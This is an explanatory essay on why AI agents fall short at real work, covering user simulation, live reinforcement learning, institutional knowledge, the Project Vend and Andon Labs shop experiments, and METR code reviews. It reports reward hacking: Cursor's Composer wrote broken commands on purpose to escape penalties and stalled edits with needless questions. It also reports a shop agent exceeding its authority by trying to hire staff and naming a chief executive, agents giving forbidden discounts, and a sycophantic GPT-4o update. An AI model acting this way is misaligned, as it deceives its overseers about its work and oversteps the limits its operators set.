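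Other analyses disagree about exactly how to read the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that plausible errors in those times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times longer or shorter. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Lengthening the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

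*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that models should be compared with people, who also fail at long tasks. It looks for the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than the people METR tested. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The objection to comparing agents with perfection is fair, but METR has played down its human reliability figures because participants had little incentive to finish long tasks. The rapid growth is well established, but "27 hours" is a rough figure.

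### Right once and right every time

Repeated success is difficult even when the work is short and easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly on each of four tries, which requires 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 85.8%, so they would make at least one mistake in about one group out of seven.

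The models' errors concentrate on certain questions, so a model that is right 97% of the time gives 16 correct answers in a row much more often than the 61% expected if errors were independent. Across all the models, about 73% of the wrong answers were on questions that depend on visual perception. A company can partly protect itself by testing for such weak spots and giving that work to someone else.

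These figures come from single questions that the models answered without tools, so they don't measure consistency over a long job. The researchers also chose questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong, which makes the models look less reliable than they would on a random set of easy questions. When four people tried one question from each group, 90.8% of their answers were correct. Kelly and colleagues didn't ask anyone to answer the same question repeatedly, so it isn't clear how often a person would get all 16 right.

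## Understanding the user and the circumstances

Suppose two of the online shop's customers, Maria and Tom, were each charged twice for a lamp. Both write to the shop's agent, "I was charged twice, please cancel this." Maria has found the lamp cheaper elsewhere and wants all her money back. Tom needs the lamp by Friday and wants to cancel only the extra charge. The agent cancels both orders and refunds every payment. A verifier that checks for a cancelled order and a full refund returns 1 in both cases, although Tom will not get the lamp he needs.

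Maria and Tom differ in their situational context, meaning the facts about the user and the circumstances that affect what the agent should do. An agent can sometimes look these facts up and sometimes has to ask for them. Training on outcomes rewards the agent for finding them only if the score depends on them.

Automatic scores can differ a lot from what users think. In τ-bench, a common test of customer-service agents, a language model plays the customer, and a program then checks whether the agent left the company's database in the expected state. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports on 451 people who played the customer instead, on 165 airline and shopping tasks. Of the conversations that failed the check, the participants considered 70.6% successful; of those that passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly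 successful. The check can be right when the customer disagrees, since a customer may be happy with a refund that the airline's rules forbid. The participants were also acting out written instructions, and this version of τ-bench has known errors. But their overall ratings were almost the same whether a conversation had passed or failed, so the check gave very little information about how well the agent had served them.

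### The argument from simulation

In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) uses an idea from robotics to explain why AI has transformed programming and mathematics much more than other professions. A robot can learn to walk in a simulator and then walk on a real floor, because the floor doesn't react to what the robot does. Hammering a nail is harder to learn this way because the simulator has to reproduce the forces between the hand and the hammer. If it is slightly wrong, the robot may learn a technique that fails with a real hammer. Roboticists call this difference between the simulator and reality the sim-to-real gap.

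Lee argues that the gap between training and use is very small in Go, programming and mathematics, where the same rules apply in both. But almost every office profession involves other people, who are nearly impossible to simulate. In robotics, a company that can't simulate a task has to pay people to demonstrate it, or release a robot that doesn't work very well yet and let it improve by trial and error. Both are much slower and more expensive than simulation, and Lee thinks AI companies face similar difficulties with office work. He therefore disagrees with the many people who expect AI to cause massive disruption in other professions in 2027 or 2028.

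This argument's two main premises are that trial and error mostly improves an agent at tasks like those it practised, and that developers can't simulate people well enough for practice. Even if both are true, they only limit what agents learn by trial and error. Language models also learn a great deal about people from human text, so an agent may handle Tom's message sensibly without having practised on a customer.

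### Practice in one environment and work in another

Good evidence supports the first premise. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents in one environment and tested them in four others. The five environments were WebShop and ALFWorld (the simulated shop and household from earlier experiments), a search task (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft) and a grid world (BabyAI). The table gives the results for a model with 7 billion parameters.

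| Trained in | Gain in that environment, in points | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---:|---:|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, training raised the agent's score by 41 points in environments where it had practised and by 3.4 points in others. Part of the larger gain probably came from learning commands specific to an environment, which couldn't have helped in any other. Within a single environment, what the agent learned carried over well to other tasks. Training on only the easier WebShop tasks raised the agent's score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

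Whether training in one environment helped in another depended on which habits were useful in both. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, because the agent learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search box. Training on BabyAI lowered the WebShop score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the agent had come to depend on the list.

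Xi and colleagues also tested whether broader training would help. An agent trained on WebShop and then on TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly more than one trained only there, and lost almost nothing on WebShop. Training in all five environments also worked well, whether in sequence or mixed together. But broader training did not reliably prepare agents for environments they hadn't seen. For example, adding BabyAI after TextCraft lowered the score on WebShop, which the agent had never practised, from 38.3 to 23.0. The study used small models and only five environments, and a large model trained in thousands might transfer its skills much better.

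A practice environment doesn't have to look like the real task either. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that practising the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban prepared agents for simulated science tasks better than the more realistic chores in ALFWorld did. The richness of the information an environment gave the agent mattered more than its realism. The first premise is therefore roughly right, but an agent needs to practise the skills a job requires, which it can sometimes do in a setting quite unlike the job. One of those skills is dealing with people who are vague or impatient, or who change their minds, and none of the five environments that Xi and colleagues used lets an agent practise it.

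### Simulated customers

The usual substitute for a person is another language model told to act like one. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the same agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. When playing the customer, GPT-4o kept only 1% of its messages short, compared with 29% for people, and 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15%. Simulators also tended to give all their details at once, and when something went wrong they often suggested another approach where a person would have complained.

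Instructing a simulator to behave more like the people in the study didn't solve this. In a small trial, the instructions made some of its habits more realistic and others less so, and its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Simulators also need to imitate many different kinds of people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) compared simulated customers with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulators were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so developers who rely on simulators may overlook problems that affect these customers.

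The most important test is whether practising on simulated users helps an agent with real ones. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small assistant that differed only in the simulated user they practised with. One practised with a language model playing a user, and another with a model trained on real people's messages to chatbots. The researchers then asked 283 people to work on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn.

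The assistant trained with the role-playing model beat the untrained assistant 50.6% of the time, which is no measurable improvement. The one trained with the more realistic simulator won 58.1% of the time. In a separate automatic test, the better simulator helped most with creative writing and made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. This fits Lee's argument well, since realistic users mattered most where success depended on the person. But it also shows that a simulator built from data on real people can already be useful. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) also reports that tests with real people confirmed the benefits of UserRL, another system for training with simulated users.

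Simulators are improving too. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator at Meta on human conversations, including some in which people explained why they sent each message and how they felt about the reply. They also trained it in 13 awkward behaviours, such as hiding its goal, gradually changing its requirements and refusing to clarify. Agents trained with this simulator averaged 29.5 points across eight environments, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The simulator-trained agents did better with all nine unfamiliar users in the test, but those users were also simulated, so it isn't clear how much of the gain would carry over to people.

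The second premise is therefore too strong if it means that simulated people are useless for training, but they still differ greatly from real people. Even a perfect simulator could only teach an agent that some customers are like Tom. The agent would still have to look for clues or ask to find out whether the current customer is one of them.

### Why an agent may not learn to ask

A better verifier could check what each customer wanted, so that cancelling Tom's order would score 0. Even then, the agent might not learn to ask. Suppose half the customers who send this message want to keep the lamp, and the agent guesses correctly half the time. If it asks but uses the answer only 10% of the time, its success rate rises from 50% to 55%. With only a few attempts to compare, training could easily miss this difference. If the agent used the answer 90% of the time, asking would raise its success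 rate to 95%, and training would quickly strengthen the habit of asking.

An agent that asks poor questions also gets few answers to practice using, and until it uses answers well, it gets little reward for asking good questions. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this trap information self-locking.

The researchers studied this in several tasks. In one, the agent had to work out a user's preferences by asking them to compare pairs of items. In another, called MediQ, it received an incomplete description of a patient and a multiple-choice medical question, and could ask a simulated patient for more information before answering. The score came only at the end. During training, the agents' rewards rose, but their questions did not become more informative and sometimes became less so.

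To find out why, the researchers kept the agents' questions the same but used fixed rules or a stronger model to interpret the replies. Asking informative questions was then much more closely related to success. The agents' poor use of the answers had hidden the value of their questions.

In another test, the researchers replaced every reply from the patient with "Unknown". Before training, this lowered the agent's accuracy by 10.8 points, from 41.3% to 30.5%. After training, it lowered accuracy by only 5.5 points, from 61.0% to 55.5%. The trained agent depended less on the patient's replies and was also more likely to stick with its first judgement. It may have learned to infer more from the initial description, so the smaller loss doesn't prove that it had become worse at using the replies. But inferring more from the description wouldn't help with Maria and Tom, whose messages are identical.

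Zou and colleagues also give a mathematical account of the trap. Let I be how much useful information the agent's questions bring in, and C how well it absorbs that information. Under some simplifying assumptions, the improvement from one small update has these approximate limits:

ΔI ≤ η · α · C

ΔC ≤ η · (β₁ · I + β₂ · C)

Here η is the training step size, and α, β₁ and β₂ are positive constants that depend on the task. If I and C are both close to zero, neither can grow quickly, so the agent may need a great many updates to escape. Self-locking also appeared with GRPO, so making more attempts at each task may not prevent it.

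The proposed remedy, AREW, gives feedback on individual steps. Each question gets a positive label if the reply contains new information and a negative label if it doesn't. The agent also states how confident it is in each possible answer, and gets a positive label when its confidence in the correct one rises. The training program then adjusts the advantage of each step:

new advantage = A + λ · u

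λ sets the strength of the adjustment. For a step with a positive label, u is 1 divided by the number of positive labels in the attempt, and for a step with a negative label it is −1 divided by the number of negative ones. If three of four questions reveal something new, each of those three gets +1/3 and the other gets −1. The adjustments add up to zero, so they move credit between steps without changing the reward for the whole attempt.

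AREW did better than ordinary training in 27 of 28 comparisons. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the score on difficult troubleshooting problems rose from 21.3 to 36.0 when only the questions were labeled, and to 42.3 when the use of answers was labeled too. On one preference task, the full method raised the score from 18.3 to 80.3. The gains on medical questions were smaller, at 7 to 11 points.

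In theory, the labels only need to be right more often than wrong, but when the researchers reversed one label in ten at random, the preference score fell from 80.3 to 40.0. This was still well above the score from ordinary training.

The researchers also tested AREW on customer service for a simulated telephone company, where both the agent and the customer can carry out repairs. With ordinary training, the agent increasingly talked the customer through repairs and used its own tools less, which solved some problems but not those that only the company could fix. AREW raised the agent's average reward from 0.20 to 0.50.

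These are large improvements from simple feedback, but the trained models had at most 14 billion parameters and the users were simulated. Labelling how well an agent uses the replies it gets also requires knowing the correct answer during training, and a company often won't know it. Questions are easier to label, but an agent could collect many positive labels by sending the customer a long questionnaire, which a real customer might abandon halfway.

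### Training on real users' reactions

A company can avoid simulating people by training on its actual users. Lee considers this slow and expensive in robotics, but it is much easier for popular software. Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day and gets almost immediate feedback on each suggestion, because the programmer either accepts it or doesn't.

To explain the method, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simple reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

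0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor used a more complicated version of this reward to train a model that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement came mainly from the model learning when not to make a suggestion.

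Cursor later applied live training to Composer, its coding agent, whose work is much harder to judge. Composer also trains in simulated sessions that Cursor makes as realistic as possible, but real requests can be very vague. In Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), task descriptions from its own engineers' sessions had a median length of 390 characters, compared with medians of 1,185 to 3,055 for public tests. In one session, an engineer wrote that a program was reporting failure even after its later attempts had succeeded, pointed to some code and logs, and asked for a fix. The cause was a bug in a separate tool that converts the code before it runs.

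Even in programming, then, part of the task is hard to reproduce. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that "It's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it." Live training uses real users instead. Cursor releases a version of Composer, collects billions of tokens from its interactions with users, and converts the users' reactions into rewards. It then updates the weights, tests that the model hasn't become worse, and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. The short cycle also keeps the data useful, because the policy gradient works best on actions chosen by the current version of the model.

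Cursor measured the effect of live training on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. With live training, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the agent responded 10.3% faster. The gains are modest, and Cursor doesn't report the underlying rates or margins of error. Some users may have complained less only because the agent was faster. Still, this is direct evidence that live training can improve an agent's work with real people, and small gains could add up over many updates.

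### How Composer avoided bad scores

Live training also gave Composer new ways to raise its reward without doing better work. Composer sometimes makes mistakes in the instructions it writes to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded these cases from the training data, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by writing a broken instruction on purpose when it was likely to fail a task.

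To see why this worked, suppose that success scores 1, failure scores −1, and the agent has a 20% chance of success. A real attempt scores an average of 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6, while a broken instruction removes the case from the data and carries no penalty. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping these cases and counting them as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they discovered the problem.

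The other problem was less obvious. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the flawed reward always gave it an incentive to ask more. The share of responses containing edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this while monitoring the agent's behaviour and changed the reward to stop the decline.

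Composer asked too many questions because asking protected it from bad scores, whereas the agents that Zou and colleagues studied asked too few because good questions earned almost no reward. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it is trying to understand the user. A good reward has to favor questions whose answers could change what the agent does and penalize those that only delay the work.

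Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, since the agent can exploit any weakness in how Cursor collects and interprets data. But they argue that cheating is also harder to sustain. In a simulation, a cheating agent gets a higher score, and nothing outside the test contradicts that score. Real users will object if the agent's work doesn't do what they need, so each attempt to cheat becomes a bug report that helps Cursor improve the training.

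This is an advantage only if someone notices the cheating and the complaint affects the reward. Users who received broken instructions may well have been annoyed, but Cursor was discarding those cases. Cursor's engineers caught the excessive questions by tracking how often the agent edited code, which a developer could also do in a simulation. Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but the difficult question is whether the reward does capture what users want. Users can also reward the wrong thing, as when a 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter them.

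### What a reaction within an hour can miss

Composer currently gets its feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit. In that time, a programmer can notice that the code doesn't run or that the agent has misunderstood the request, but usually can't find out whether the code will be hard to maintain or contains a security flaw that nobody exploits until months later. An edit may also remain in place only because nobody has looked at it closely, and a user who gives up in frustration doesn't send a message saying so.

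The person who gives the feedback may also not be the person affected. Suppose the online shop's developer accepts a repair that stops the double charges but sends some refunds to the wrong card. The agent's edit counts as a success because the developer accepted it. The first complaint comes a month later, from a customer who returned a lamp. By then Cursor could have released 144 new versions of the agent, at one every five hours. Even if the shop traced the complaint to that edit, the feedback would concern a much older policy, and many later updates would have built on the mistaken reward.

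Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents work in the background for hours at a time, and clearer because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. Clearer feedback should help with mistakes a user can see in the finished work, but the developer in this example would still have approved the repair. The agent will also have fewer scores to learn from, each covering many more actions.

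## Knowledge that an organisation holds but has not written down

Suppose the online shop sells lamps to a local hospital. The shop's staff always leave the invoice out of the box, because the hospital pays from a monthly statement and once paid for the same lamps twice. Nobody has written this down, and the packers learned it from whoever trained them. An agent that takes over the work will put an invoice in the box, as it does for every other business customer, and the order will contain no sign that this is wrong.

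Institutional knowledge is the knowledge of how an organisation does things, held by its people and contained in its procedures. Much of it is unwritten. It differs from situational context, which changes from case to case. Tom may change his mind about wanting his lamp, for example, but the agent can ask him. The invoice rule stays the same for years, but to learn it the agent would have to ask the right colleague a question that it has no reason to think of. Institutional knowledge also differs from general expertise, such as bookkeeping or consumer law, because anyone can learn that from textbooks, which don't cover how this hospital works.

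Anyone who knows the invoice rule could write it down in a sentence, but some knowledge is much harder to state. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a familiar face in a crowd without being able to explain how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi worked out a rule that cyclists follow to balance, in which the sharpness of each turn depends on the angle of lean and the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it doesn't help anyone to ride. An experienced packer may likewise sense that an order is fraudulent without being able to list the signs.

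Machines can learn some tacit knowledge from examples. Face-recognition software learned from millions of photographs to do a task that nobody could have written rules for. But a single organisation rarely has millions of examples of anything, and some of its unwritten rules come up only a few times a year.

### Why trial and error finds rare rules slowly

Suppose one order in 500 comes from the hospital. The chance that a run of n orders includes at least one of them is

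P = 1 − (1 − 1/500)ⁿ

If the agent practises in episodes of 100 orders, each episode has an 18% chance of containing anything about the invoice rule. The table shows how long a shop with 20 orders a day would need, and what happens if it has 50 unwritten rules that are each this rare.

| Orders handled | Days | Chance that a given rule has come up | Rules that have come up, out of 50 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
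| 100 | 5 | 18% | 9 |
| 500 | 25 | 63% | 32 |
| 1,500 | 75 | 95% | 48 |

Even when a rule comes up, the agent may not learn it. Suppose the agent happens to leave out the invoice 5% of the time. If it attempts an episode with one hospital order eight times, there is a 34% chance that some attempts include the invoice and others leave it out. Only 18% of episodes include a hospital order, so about 6% of groups of eight attempts contain any information about the rule. The final score also covers all 100 orders, and the invoice is only one of many things that could lower it. The mistake may not affect the score at all, because the hospital may not notice a double payment for months.

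A rule that everyone obeys is hard to learn for a different reason. If staff have left the invoice out of the hospital's boxes for ten years, the shop's records contain no complaint about an invoice. An agent could copy the pattern from the records, and that would often be enough, but it couldn't tell whether leaving out the invoice is a requirement or a habit the shop could safely drop. To find out by trial and error, it would have to include an invoice, and someone would have to connect any complaint from the hospital with that box.

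A new employee faces the same difficulty, but a colleague can stop them before the box leaves and explain why. An agent with a notes file can also learn the rule from one such correction. Learning is slow when the agent has to discover the rule without being told.

### A shop in an office lunchroom

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent ran a real business among people who knew far more about the place than it did. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, which made the simulated business Vending-Bench. The shop was a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, first ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set prices, kept notes, talked to customers on Slack, and emailed Andon Labs when the shelves needed restocking.

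The shop lost money in this first phase. According to Anthropic, Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave other items away. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

Most of these were ordinary shopkeeping failures, but two involved facts about this particular office. Claudius charged $3.00 for a Coke Zero next to a staff refrigerator that held the same drink for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. It also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When one of them remarked that 99% of its customers were Anthropic employees, Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

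In both cases someone told Claudius what it needed to know, but it either didn't act on the information or didn't retain it. Anthropic described learning and memory as substantial challenges in this phase.

### Procedures, tools and a manager

In the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and opened shops in New York and London. Loss-making weeks became rare. Claudius's inventory now showed what it had paid for each item. It also had software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment before ordering anything. A separate agent, Clothius, took over custom clothing and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit.

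One of the most effective changes was to require Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before replying to a customer who asked for a new product. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Anthropic concluded that "bureaucracy matters", since procedures and checklists provide "a kind of institutional memory" that helps employees avoid common mistakes. In this case, however, people had noticed the mistakes and changed the instructions, so Claudius did not learn the procedure from its own experience.

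Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval Claudius needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the whole price of an item instead of part of it. It denied more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable in spite of Cash. The two agents used the same model and had many of the same blind spots, so Cash had no extra knowledge of the business.

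Both agents also failed to notice when they needed someone else's advice. An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Cash were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law that bans such contracts. The law is public, so the model could in principle have known about it, but most shop managers haven't heard of it either. A company protects itself with a routine, such as sending unusual contracts to a lawyer, that works even when the person following it doesn't know the relevant law.

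The agents were also confused about who could decide what. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the employee who had reported it as a security officer, although it had no authority to employ anyone. It offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the manager agent's name, Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the people running the project had to step in.

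Anthropic did not train a model to be a shopkeeper in either phase of Project Vend, so the project is not evidence that trial-and-error training fails to teach shopkeeping. After the first phase, Anthropic suggested reinforcement learning that rewards sound business decisions as a possible longer-term improvement. This might well work for mistakes such as selling below cost, which happen often and appear in the accounts. Anthropic also suspects that many of the problems arose because the model had been trained to be helpful, and so dealt with customers like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, training had taught the model a habit that was useful in a chatbot but harmful in a shop.

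The results show that a large improvement can accompany better tools and instructions, without any special training. They don't show how much each change helped, because the newer models arrived at about the same time and Anthropic's employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. An agent might learn to protect its profit margin by practising in thousands of simulated shops, but it wouldn't learn what is in the refrigerator next door.

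### A store and a café in 2026

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines run by AI agents in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users and $14,000 in sales. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from Andon Labs staff. They often gave discounts that their instructions forbade. Reminding an agent of its profit goal helped keep it on track, which suggests that it had the right instruction but gave too much weight to the latest customer.

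In 2026 the company moved on to a store and a café. According to Fortune (2026), each has a lead agent that directs other agents responsible for purchasing, customer communications and logistics. The store, Andon Market in San Francisco, began in April with a budget of $100,000. Its lead agent, Luna, chose the merchandise and hired the staff, whom Andon Labs formally employs.

Luna also wrote a staff handbook that called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days. One employee then came late to 17 of 23 shifts. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory and that the agent kept forgiving the lateness. Eventually Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory thoroughly for the guidelines and to consider whether the employee was the right fit. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human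 worker* (2026) reports that Luna then recommended dismissal, and that people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. The Star says Luna used Claude Opus 4.8, while Stan says it used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In this case Luna had written the rule down itself, but nothing about a late arrival prompted it to look the rule up. The episode is weaker evidence about memory than it first appears, because Andon Labs' question also hinted at the answer. Luna had already issued warnings and arranged extra training, so it may have held back from going further even if it remembered the handbook.

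The Stockholm café opened in mid-April, managed by an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity contract, obtained permits and hired baristas. In *The barista is human*, Brooks (2026) describes how Mona ordered far too much bread on some days and on others missed the bakeries' deadlines, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thinks the cause was probably Mona's limited context window, which meant it lost the record of what it had already ordered. Mona also messaged the baristas outside working hours, which is considered bad practice in Swedish workplaces.

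Mona made other mistakes because it did not know the premises. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café that has no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling. It applied for an outdoor seating permit with its own sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back.

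Anyone who has stood in the kitchen knows that it has no stove, so people could easily forget to tell the agent. The baristas corrected Mona quickly, but only after it had bought the eggs. Mona's mistakes also affected outsiders, since it often sent suppliers several emails marked "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change a mistaken order. Willison argues that it is unethical to take up the time of people who never agreed to be part of the experiment.

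Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, reported in September that the store was losing money but that its employees were content. By November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days running the model cost as much as the café took in, or more, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*. Even at ten purchases a day, a situation that arises once in 500 purchases comes up only about every 50 days. The mistaken orders are better evidence of what the agent didn't know than the café's financial results are, because many new cafés lose money and there is no similar café with a human manager to compare it with.

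### Code that passes the tests and still gets rejected

Software allows a more careful comparison, because automatic tests and people who know the project can both assess the same work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its code changes in detail and found that the projects could not have accepted any of them as written.

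Four of those 15 changes had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other weaknesses, such as being hard to maintain. The main function was also wrong in one of them. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each change, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original developers had taken on average per task.

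The reviewers in that study did not maintain the projects. For a larger follow-up, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code. Without knowing which were which, they reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 written by people, which the projects had accepted years before. Nearly all the AI changes had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

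The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers would accept 34% of a model's changes, for example, its adjusted score is 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the tests, and the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

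They gave three main reasons for rejecting a change:

- The code was of poor quality, for example because it was wordy or didn't follow the project's standards.
- It solved the problem but broke something else.
- It didn't solve the problem, although it passed the tests.

Only the first of these clearly concerns how a particular project does things, and even there, an agent could have learned many of the conventions by reading. METR judged that the tasks in its 2025 study required no private information, since the developers held their discussions in public and documented their projects well. But a task description may still omit things that the developers settled between themselves. OpenAI, which no longer evaluates models on SWE-bench Verified, points out that such tasks often grew out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the description, the accepted code and the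 tests don't always match.

Such standards are also hard to determine. The 68% figure means that the maintainers would have sent back about a third of the work their own projects had accepted. Some standards may have changed since then, and maintainers may disagree about what is good enough. An agent trained on their decisions would therefore receive a noisy reward.

METR does not claim that agents cannot meet these standards. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. Better instructions might fix many of the problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, and the strongest models of late 2026 are much newer than any in the study. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but METR considers this weak evidence. The difference is no longer statistically significant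 when the analysis includes only the leading model at each date.

### Writing the knowledge down and finding it again

Writing down the rules that people can state is the simplest remedy, and it doesn't depend on which model the organisation uses. Rejections are a good source of such rules. If a maintainer sends back three changes in a row for missing documentation, adding one sentence to the agent's instructions may prevent another rejection for the same reason.

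Agents can break a rule even when it is written down. Andon Labs' vending agents gave forbidden discounts, and some agents in *YC-Bench* broke rules in their own notes. The inventory change in Project Vend avoided part of this problem because the purchase price appeared whenever Claudius looked up an item. The online shop could attach the invoice rule to the hospital's customer record, so that the rule appears with every hospital order.

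An organisation with thousands of pages of procedures can't show all of them to the agent at once. With retrieval, software searches the documents and adds the relevant passages to the text the model reads. This works well when something in the task prompts the agent to search. But a hospital order looks like any other, so an agent may never search for special rules about it, just as Luna didn't search for its attendance policy. Retrieval can also return an outdated rule unless someone removes the old version when the rule changes.

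Persistent memory lets an agent write notes and revise them from one job to the next. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *Continual Learning in Transition* and find that research is expanding from changing a model's weights to also changing the software around it. This software can include memory, a library of skills the agent has built, and rules of behaviour it refines after feedback. The survey organises these methods but doesn't test them against each other, so it can't show which retains knowledge best.

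In experiments on long runs, experience usually helped agents, but it could also preserve a mistake, such as the faulty contacts script in *No Reset*. Updating notes is as much a problem as remembering them, because an agent must notice that a note is outdated before it can correct it.

### Training on one organisation's work

Some knowledge can't be recorded in notes because nobody can put it into words, such as a packer's sense of fraud or a maintainer's taste in code. For this knowledge, an organisation could adjust a model's weights using its own past decisions. Cursor, for example, plans to specialise its coding agent for particular organisations. This should work best where there are many examples and quick reactions, as with code reviews in a large company. It is poorly suited to the hospital's invoices, because a year of 7,300 orders would include only about 15 such invoices.

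Such training also risks catastrophic forgetting. In TRACE, a test described by Hou and colleagues, training on a series of new tasks weakened models' general ability, instruction following and safety training. Another study found that language models lost domain knowledge and reasoning ability as this kind of training continued, and that larger models forgot more within the range of 1 to 7 billion parameters.

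These losses are partly avoidable. One group of researchers found that some apparent forgetting is recoverable, because the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it properly to the task. Keeping the lowest layers fixed largely prevented this. Another group trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on new text mixed with a small amount of the original kind, and performance on the original kind hardly fell. Reinforcement learning also tends to cause less forgetting than training on fixed examples, since the model learns from its own attempts and stays closer to its earlier behaviour. But keeping general abilities intact doesn't show that a model has learned how a particular company works, or that it can drop a practice the company has abandoned.

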